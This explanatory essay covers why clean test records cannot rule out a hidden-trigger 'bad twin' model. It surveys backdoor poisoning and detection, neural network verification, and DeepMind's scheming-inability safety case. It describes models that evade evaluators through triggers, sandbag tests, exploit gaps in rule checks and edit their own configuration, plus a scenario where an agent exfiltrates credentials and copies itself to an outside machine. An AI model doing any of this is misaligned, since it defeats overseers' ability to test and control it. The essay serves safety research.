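Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers except when the trigger is present. Let e be the probability that a random test contains the trigger, d the probability that a case in real use contains it, and L the extra harm that the unsafe model does in a triggered case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average harm per case in use is then higher for the unsafe model by dL. Evaluators run m random tests and estimate this average for the model they have. Whatever method they use, their expected error for at least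 one of the two models is at least

(dL/4)(1 − e)^m

The factor (1 − e)^m is the probability that all m tests miss the trigger. When that happens, the two models give the same answers, so the evaluators have to publish the same estimate for both. The true values are dL apart, so that estimate cannot be close to both.

Suppose that the trigger appears in one test in a million but in one in ten cases of real use, that it makes the unsafe model do the maximum harm, and that the evaluators run 100,000 tests. All of the tests miss the trigger with probability 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905, and the bound is

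(0.1 × 1/4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.023

If anything, the bound is generous to the evaluators. If the safe model does no harm, the true harm rates in use are 0 for the safe model and 0.1 for the unsafe one. After a clean record, the best hedge is to publish a figure a little under 0.05, which is wrong by about 0.05 for either model. By the rule of three, the same record puts the harm rate in testing below 0.003%. That is correct even for the unsafe model, whose harm rate is 0.0001% in testing and 10% in use.

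This is a worst-case result from a single-author preprint. Srivastava constructed the unsafe model for the proof and does not claim that ordinary training produces models like it. The theorem also assumes that the model gives no sign of danger unless the trigger is present. A real model might become slightly more likely to give a harmful reply when the input resembles the trigger, and evaluators who measured those probabilities could notice the increase.

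The bound is much weaker if evaluators are adaptive, meaning that they choose each test based on earlier answers. It becomes (eL/4)(1 − me), or only about 0.0000002 with the same numbers. To defeat every search strategy, Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that each new test has the same probability e of hitting it. But this makes the trigger as rare in use as it is in testing, so the two models differ in risk by only about eL. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a skilled search would give a very accurate estimate.

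Srivastava needs an extra cryptographic assumption to make the trigger common in use while still hiding it from adaptive evaluators. Someone in the deployment environment attaches to every input the solution to a puzzle that the evaluators cannot solve. The construction fails if evaluators can pick a solution and compute the puzzle that it solves, which someone with access to the weights might be able to do.

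For white-box testing, Srivastava assumes that evaluators have a probe, a tool that uses the model's internals to detect the trigger more accurately than chance. The number of samples they need then depends on the quality of the probe, not on how rare the trigger is in testing. But a probe is hard to check against a trigger that nobody has seen. The result also assumes a random sample of inputs from real use, and evaluators with such a sample would hardly need the probe, because if d is 0.1, 30 of those inputs would include the trigger with 96% probability.

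### A medical agent with two possible world models

In Srivastava's example, three million random tests would probably reveal the trigger. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind describe a case where unlimited data of the same kind would not help. They consider agents that act as if they had a world model, a representation of what causes what, without claiming that this representation literally exists inside the system.

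Their example is a medical agent that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1, and patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The first table shows what happens to each type under each treatment. It is the same for both world models the agent might have, A and B.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | With treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
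|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill | well |
| 2 | 0 | ill | well |
| 3 | 0 | well | ill |
| 4 | 1 | well | well |
| 5 | 0 | ill | ill |
| **Share well** | | **40%** | **60%** |

If the agent wants as many patients as possible to be well, it prefers treatment 1 under either world model. A and B match for every type of patient, so even an observer who could see a patient's type would find no difference between them.

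Now suppose that doctors use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The world models make these predictions:

| Patient type | A, treatment 0 | A, treatment 1 | B, treatment 0 | B, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | well | ill | well |
| 2 | ill | ill | well | ill |
| 3 | ill | well | well | ill |
| 4 | well | well | well | well |
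| 5 | ill | well | well | ill |
| **Share well** | **20%** | **80%** | **80%** | **40%** |

Types 1 and 4 already had blood pressure at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them and their rows stay the same. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed at that level. An agent with model A would keep choosing treatment 1, because it expects that treatment to win by 0.8 to 0.2. With model B, it would switch to treatment 0, because it expects treatment 1 to lose by 0.4 to 0.8. Someone who had watched the agent choose treatment 1 a million times could not tell which it would do.

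Bellot and colleagues also work out when an observer *can* rule out a decision. If the agent has no further information about the patient, the rule is fairly simple. For each treatment, the observer takes the patients whose blood pressure is usually at level 1, since their results are known, and assumes either the worst or the best about everyone else:

worst case = P(level 1 and well)

best case = P(level 1 and well) + P(level 0)

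The observer can rule out a treatment if and only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. Treatment 0 has a best case of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is better than treatment 1's worst case of 0.4. Treatment 1 has a best case of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, which is better than treatment 0's worst case of 0.2. The observer therefore cannot rule out either treatment.

The answer would be different if 95% of patients usually had blood pressure at level 1. Suppose that treatment 1 made 90% of those patients well and treatment 0 made 50% of them well. The worst case for treatment 1 would be 0.855 and the best case for treatment 0 would be 0.525, so the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0. An observer could rule out a dangerous decision in the same way, without anyone testing the new condition. Whether this is possible depends on how much of the observed data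 already resembles that condition.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The agent's world model has to be right about the effects of each treatment in the original setting, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding. The agent has to choose whatever it expects to work best, and the observer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues show that each assumption can be loosened, but this weakens the guarantee. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the agent could rate treatment 1 as much as 0.55 worse than treatment 0, compared with 0.4 before. The data rule out nothing if the agent's real goal is unconnected to the one the observer has measured, or if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what.

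### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if no one examines it before t and it is blue. Suppose t is still in the future. Every emerald examined so far is then both green and grue. This evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

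We can define a similar word for models. A model "grefuses" a request if evaluators tested the request before release and the model refused it, or if they did not test it and the model would comply. After 10,000 refusals in testing, the record fits "this model always grefuses" as well as it fits "this model always refuses". The look-up table does always grefuse. The trigger in Srivastava's unsafe model and the second drug in the medical agent example both correspond to time t.

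Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems artificial depends on which words we start with. Its definition mentions a time because we start with "green" and "blue". He called a thing "bleen" if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if no one does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem artificial to them.

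Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have often used "green" to draw conclusions about things they had not yet examined, and have almost never used "grue" this way. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict, he recommended choosing the one whose terms have the longer record of such use.

This is a fair description of what careful people do, but it does not explain why unexamined emeralds should match their predictions. It also helps less with language models than with emeralds, because the record of successful predictions using the word "refuses" comes from people. Someone who refuses to help build a weapon when asked in the present tense will almost certainly refuse when the request is phrased in the past tense, but a language model may not. People have applied the word to language models for only a few years, and some of the predictions have failed.

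Goodman also held that a hypothesis can gain support from a more general one, which he called an overhypothesis. Suppose someone draws a red marble from a bag in a large stack, and in each bag she has already emptied from that stack, all the marbles were the same colour. The red marble is then good evidence that the whole bag is red, though it would be very weak evidence if she knew nothing about the stack. Evaluators have roughly similar background knowledge when they know how a company trains its models and how its other models turned out.

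### What would exclude the bad twin

In all these examples the bad twin may be improbable, but the grounds for thinking so have to come from something other than the test record. Suppose that before testing, a company thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has Srivastava's unsafe model rather than the safe one. The unsafe model is 0.905 times as likely as the safe one to pass all 100,000 tests, so a clean record lowers that chance only to about 0.0009. Since the unsafe model does harm in one case in ten, the expected harm rate in use is about 0.00009, which is 90 times the one-in-a-million limit that a company might set in its safety claim. To meet that limit, the company would have to start with a chance of about 1 in 90,000 and have reasons for that figure.

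Some of those reasons are easy to obtain. If evaluators write their tests after training has finished and keep them private, the weights cannot contain a look-up table of the answers. This does not rule out a trigger that someone chose in advance, or a model that detects general signs of a test, as some models do without being designed to.

A company could also try to show that nobody tampered with the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove to its customer that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers the customer provided. They point out that this works only if the customer chooses the method and buys nothing but computing power. A company that trains its own model controls the code and the random numbers, but it usually also trains on text by strangers, some of whom may have wanted to plant a backdoor.

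Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines what strangers could achieve in this way. Kaneko assumes that the model gets the rule for recognising a trigger only from labelled examples in the training data, some with the trigger and some without. Training then produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so the training procedure has learnt the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. A rule too hard for any efficient procedure to learn therefore cannot get into a model through such examples, even if the attacker has a secret key.

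Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on the number in a single position, the attacked models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither set of models did better than chance. The attacked models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

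If the premise holds, it excludes triggers that are impossible to reconstruct in principle, but not an ordinary trigger that nobody has come across. The defender needs examples of the trigger, and a clean record contains none. Kaneko found that an existing search method could get usable examples from the model itself when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings, although with more than two strings the defender usually needed more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The premise also doesn't cover someone who edits the weights directly. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues had already used this method in 2024 to build cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

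More is possible if the company trusts the original model and doubts only the later fine-tuning. Khilar compares the two sets of weights and looks for a token to which the fine-tuned model has become unusually sensitive, relative to a few fine-tuned models known to be clean. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked candidate was part of the trigger, and Khilar never had to run the suspect model. However, the task was artificial, the models had well under a billion parameters, and an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. The method also finds a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values.

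Training may have no tendency to produce a hidden switch unless someone adds one. *Sleeper Agents* is not evidence against this, because its models were deliberately given switches. One argument for it is that a switch needs extra machinery, which training would not favour. But the extra machinery may be small. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with a planted trigger that changes the language of the output. They listed the ten attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) most involved in processing the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language in normal text. Depending on the model, between three and six heads were on both lists. The trigger seems to use some of the machinery that the models needed anyway, so a bad twin may differ from a good model by less than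 one might expect.

None of these premises helps with the medical agent, because nobody tampered with it and neither of its world models contains a hidden switch. Its developers could watch it treat some patients who take the second drug, and Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from additional settings can narrow the range of possible decisions. Alternatively, the developers could rely on the causal premise that blood pressure at level 1 has the same effect on recovery whether it is natural or due to the drug, and that the agent's world model reflects this. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1, treatment 1 cures all and treatment 0 cures half, so the agent would choose treatment 1. This premise excludes both A and B, but it concerns the world model that the agent has learnt, and the agent's choices in the original setting are the same whether or not the premise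 is true.

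## A collision-avoidance network: proof in place of tests

Two models with identical test results can behave differently on untested inputs. A proof that covers every input would rule this out, and researchers can produce such proofs for small neural networks. The networks they have studied most come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

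ACAS Xu originally used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to look up the best advice for each situation. That might not fit in the memory of certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. The system chooses which network to run based on the previous advice and how soon the aircraft will be at the same height. The network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and one for each possible turn (weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

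Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that these tests could not rule out faults, because the inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the simulated points. They wrote a program, also called Reluplex, to prove properties of the networks instead.

### Covering inputs that nobody tried

The hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. A toy network with one such unit is enough to show how a proof works. Let its inputs x and y lie between 0 and 0.6, and let

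h = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = 2h − 1

Suppose a positive output would be dangerous. Since x and y are each at most 0.6, x + y − 1 is at most 0.2. So h is at most 0.2, and the output is at most 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6. We can prove this without running the network. Running it on a grid of points 0.001 apart would take 361,201 tests and still leave out the points in between.

The proof bounds the network's output for every input in this region, including inputs nobody ever enters. For example, if someone entered x = 0.31 and y = 0.47, the output would be at most −0.6. The toy network therefore satisfies the strict reading of "would not".

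A solver reaches the same conclusion by looking for a counterexample, an input that makes the output greater than −0.6. It splits the problem into two cases. If x + y − 1 is zero or negative, then h is 0 and the output is −1. If x + y − 1 is positive, the output is 2x + 2y − 3, which is at most −0.6. Neither case contains a counterexample, so none exists. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method handles efficiently.

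With n units there can be 2^n cases, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of them. Often the bounds on the inputs show which case a unit is in. If x and y were at most 0.4 in the toy network, x + y − 1 could never be positive and there would be nothing to split. Reluplex also lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input during the search, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits into cases only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every problem of this kind, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

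### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on a single network and others on nearly all 45.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
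| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |
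| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear" | 1 | proved | 6 |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. Property 2 failed because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property needed correcting. Property 8 failed on an input where the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the plan was to retrain the network.

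### Correct advice and collisions

Each proof covers only the region its property describes. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. All 42 networks advise a turn for every combination of inputs in that region.

This doesn't show that the aircraft would miss each other. At these speeds they close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. A strong turn is 3 degrees per second, which moves the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. A proof that they wouldn't collide has to include the motion of the aircraft and the advice that the networks give every second.

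Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted that proof. They assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance with the system in use. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

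The search usually found a route to a near collision in under a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such routes without the rounding, the original networks failed too. In one case the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger. These failures don't contradict the earlier proofs, because the networks can satisfy property 3 at every point in its region and still cause a collision somewhere else.

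Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the original system only if engineers add the same rounding to it. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Just below the proven speed range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a near collision.

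Random simulation would have been a poor way to find that failure. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations in which the aircraft were converging in height. They averaged 0.07 near collisions per batch, so at least 93 of the batches had none. In all 150 million runs, no near collision involved a drone flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

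A proof about a network usually treats its parameters and calculations as exact real numbers, but computers round. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex itself in rounded (floating-point) arithmetic for speed. They monitored the error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited rounding errors to find inputs that violated robustness claims a verifier had supposedly proved.

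More careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but not for the rounding that happens when the network runs. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly and rounds it to 2^53. Reordered as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, the same calculation gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some vary the order from run to run.

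In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response. The machine a network runs on triggers the change, so searching through inputs on another machine would not reveal it. Every verifier they tested gave wrong guarantees about these networks. For a network trained without tampering and with a wide margin, like the 0.6 in the toy example, ordinary rounding errors are far too small to matter. If someone may have tampered with the weights, the proof has to cover the arithmetic of the machine the network will run on. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as one way to make such a proof possible.

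### Larger networks and vaguer properties

Verification has improved a great deal since Reluplex. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which researchers compare their tools. The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified for it concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, in some cases a single pixel. The competition also included two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their creators had reduced the number of layers because transformers are so hard to verify. Tools often run out of time on hard problems, so a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that its properties were verified.

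A small language model with 8 billion parameters is about 58 times as large as that image classifier and 100,000 times as large as those transformers. Size is one obstacle. Another is that a solver needs a precise description of the inputs and of the forbidden outputs. For ACAS Xu, both descriptions are inequalities between a few numbers. For the weapons claim, they would have to cover every way an untrained person might ask for help and all the instructions that would work.

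*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this difficulty for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the model never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to identify the model's beliefs from its internals. A third option is to train a classifier to recognise harmful text and prove that the model's outputs never trigger it. That property is precise, but a model could satisfy it and still give working instructions for causing harm that the classifier fails to recognise.

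### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless think that proof, or something close to it, is the right goal for powerful systems. Their proposal combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Bak and Tran's study has the same structure. Its world model is the equations of flight, and its specification is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

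Under the proposal, the verifier can check what a model produces instead of the model itself, so no one has to verify billions of parameters. For example, a large model could design a small flight controller, which engineers could use only if it came with a proof. How the large model arrived at the design would not matter. But this works much better for products like controllers than for a chatbot's advice.

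The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model then does so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. A 99.9% guarantee requires an ε of about one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this by experiment would take about 3 million error-free comparisons with reality. The proof shifts the testing from the AI system to the world model, though centuries of evidence already support some world models, such as the equations of flight.

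One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is not fully convincing, because a model inside an AI system may not be one that people can read and check. They concede that for human behaviour there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and suggest defining a set of things people might do and proving safety for all of them. For the weapons claim, that set would have to include people trying to misuse every answer, and few useful answers are safe no matter who receives them.

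Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The evaluators in the earlier examples assumed, often without saying so, that real use would resemble testing. Explicit assumptions can still be false, but critics can identify and challenge them.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its argument on how developers train a model. It describes a system that would estimate the probability of statements about the world and have no goals of its own. The system's training data would distinguish measured or proved facts from things people have merely claimed, so that it would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating them. The system would be "disinterested" in the sense that training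 would never reward it for what happens after people use its predictions. A guardrail would use the same predictor to estimate the harm an answer might cause, and withhold the answer if the estimate was too high.

They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a specified kind of harm with too high a probability in spite of the guardrail:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

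Training loss measures how far a predictor is from the ideal predictor for the same data. At each level of loss, some fraction of randomly initialised predictors is dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the most by which training can multiply it. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion instead, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing.

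The inequality does little more than keep track of the quantities involved, so the argument depends on reasons for thinking that R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues consider harms that could occur only if the predictor underestimated the danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way. If 40 separate misjudgements were necessary and each had an independent probability of one half, only about one predictor in a trillion would make them all. But a network uses the same weights for every question, so one underlying error could produce all 40. R would then be far larger, just as several versions of a program fail together more often than independence predicts.

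The argument about C is that nothing in training favours dangerous predictors, since training never takes the consequences of predictions into account. A feature that training rewards might still happen to correlate with danger. Bengio and colleagues accept this and include the effect in C, which they expect to be small because the correlation would be accidental. Accidental correlations can be strong, however, and measuring this one would require experiments on real training runs.

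Bengio and colleagues also address the worry that a capable predictor would develop a hidden goal anyway, such as making the world easier to predict. They reply that the data are fixed before training, so steering the world would not benefit the predictor. They admit that a network could hold beliefs that do not appear in its output, but argue that it would still need the coordinated errors counted in R to do serious harm. This reply depends on R being small, so it is not a separate reason for confidence.

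Even if both premises hold, the argument does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, attacks through cleverly written queries, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It also does not apply to today's language models, whose developers commonly reward them for how people react to their answers. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for preparing the training data but have not supplied a finished method for doing so.

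The company that feared it had Srivastava's unsafe model needed reasons other than its test results to put the chance of that at 1 in 90,000 or less. Measuring C and R for a real training process, and showing that C times R was below 1 in 90,000, would have given it such a reason.

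## Gemini 2.5 Pro: from inability in tests to safety in use

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will behave, but developers still have to decide whether to release one. Some set out their reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on something people can check, such as a test result. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would invalidate one of these steps.

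In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

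P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(causes the harm, given that it schemes)

In an inability argument, a developer tries to show that the first or the last factor is small. Balesni and colleagues observed that developers had so far relied mainly on such arguments, and they thought the science behind the middle factor was too immature to support a safety case.

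Showing that a model is unable to cause a harm is attractive because it would rule out that harm under many untested conditions at once. A hidden trigger can change what a model tries to do, but a model without the necessary skill will fail whatever the trigger is. To make this argument, the developer has to show that the model lacks the skill and that the harm requires it.

### The argument in six steps

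The fullest public account of DeepMind's reasoning, apart from the original, comes from an outside review, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do.
2. The company will oversee the model at least as well as it oversees its staff.
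3. So a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.
4. It would also need basic situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use relevant details of its deployment setting.
5. Tests show that the model lacks that level of stealth, or that it lacks basic awareness.
6. So the model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it was misaligned.

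The logic is sound, since if harm needs both abilities, the absence of either prevents it. DeepMind claimed evidence that the model lacked both. The argument concerned internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff, and Phuong and colleagues expected it to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months.

### Sixteen tests

Step 5 rests on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one test of each kind. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the model works as a customer-support agent that can close more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and exploit the gaps. In "Max Tokens", a setting in the agent's configuration limits how much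 it can write at a time. The task needs a longer answer, so the agent has to notice the limit and change its own configuration.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model's technical report. Whether two out of eleven amounts to lacking basic awareness depends on where the pass mark is set, and Phuong and colleagues called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They also warned readers about the human scores used for comparison in the stealth tests, which came from very few people and varied a lot.

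In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, had solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. The report elsewhere mentions five stealth tests, so the two models' stealth scores are hard to compare. Google DeepMind called this approach to misalignment exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

The result still mattered. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind's own experts agreed that this could affect users in rare situations, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. They gave less weight to evidence of the model's tendency to deceive because of evidence that its abilities were limited.

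### Harm without stealth

Barrett's team of six spent about four person-months reviewing the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong clarified the main claim for them before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft of the review. The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, had developed with John Rushby. Each member first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. They then tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's temptation to look for support.

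They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. Though harsh for a research sketch, that standard seems fair here because DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and, a few months later, relied on the same reasoning to discount the finding about deception.

Step 1 fared worst. DeepMind's diagram of the argument lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for it, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than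 four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access made a change that the ordinary controls failed to stop, and no one had to hide anything.

How much these incidents weaken the safety case depends partly on what "severe" means, which the safety case doesn't define. The reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. The CrowdStrike outage meets that threshold, but the Knight Capital incident does not. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. A defender of the safety case could argue that even the CrowdStrike outage doesn't fit that description.

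A defender could also make the less convincing reply that both events were accidents, whereas step 1 is about people who mean to cause harm. Reviewers who approve a disastrous change because they do not notice what it will do would probably approve the same change from a saboteur, who could afterwards call it a mistake. But most faulty changes do little damage, and picking one that does a great deal takes knowledge of the systems involved, which is close to what DeepMind means by situational awareness. The counterexamples therefore weaken the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth much more than the claim that it would need situational awareness.

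The reviewers also argued against the need for awareness, but on different grounds. A model has to work out its situation only if it hasn't been given that information, and in real use, instructions, retrieved documents and stored notes from earlier sessions may contain a good deal of it. The software around the model can also provide some of the stealth, because a chain of small actions can cause harm even if no single action looks suspicious. In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher runs an agent in a test environment that mistakenly has a privileged account and open internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends them out and sets itself up on an outside machine. The reviewers judged that the agent would need skill in hacking and long-term planning, and that stealth and awareness would be helpful but not necessary.

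Phuong and colleagues had anticipated several of these objections. They wrote that a model might have some other superhuman skill, such as writing code no reviewer could follow, or act too fast for people to intervene. They added that models might have more opportunities than employees to do harm, and that a company might oversee them less closely to save money. Each of these is a defeater for steps 1 to 3. They still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate how likely any defeater was.

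### Failing and not trying

Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise that it cannot finish the task unless it changes a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues put the number of distinct tests at about three.

Suppose that a model with basic awareness has a 30% chance of failing any one of the nine configuration tests. If its results are independent, it will fail all nine with probability 0.3^9, or about 1 in 50,000, so nine failures would be strong evidence that a model lacks basic awareness. But if all nine tests depend on a single skill, which the model either has or lacks, the probability of failing all nine is 30%, the same as for one test. The real tests probably fall between these extremes, since the Gemini models solved some and failed others.

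A second problem would remain even with eleven quite different tests. They record whether the model edited the file, and a model may leave the file alone because it does not understand its situation or because it understands and does not act. The transcript can be the same in both cases. Phuong and colleagues listed deliberate underperformance in tests, called sandbagging, among their caveats, along with evaluation awareness and the possibility that better supporting software would raise the scores. The safety case depends on the model's capability, but its behavior in the tests may reflect its propensity instead.

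The reviewers weighed the evidence by how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Confirmation theory, the study of how evidence supports hypotheses, has several measures of this, including the likelihood ratio that Kaur applied to clean records.

Suppose a model without awareness would do this badly 95% of the time, and a model with awareness would do so 50% of the time because it is clumsy with tools or gives up early. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so someone who began with even odds should now be about 66% confident that awareness is missing. If a model with awareness would always fail on purpose, the ratio drops to 0.95, and the failures are no longer evidence that awareness is missing.

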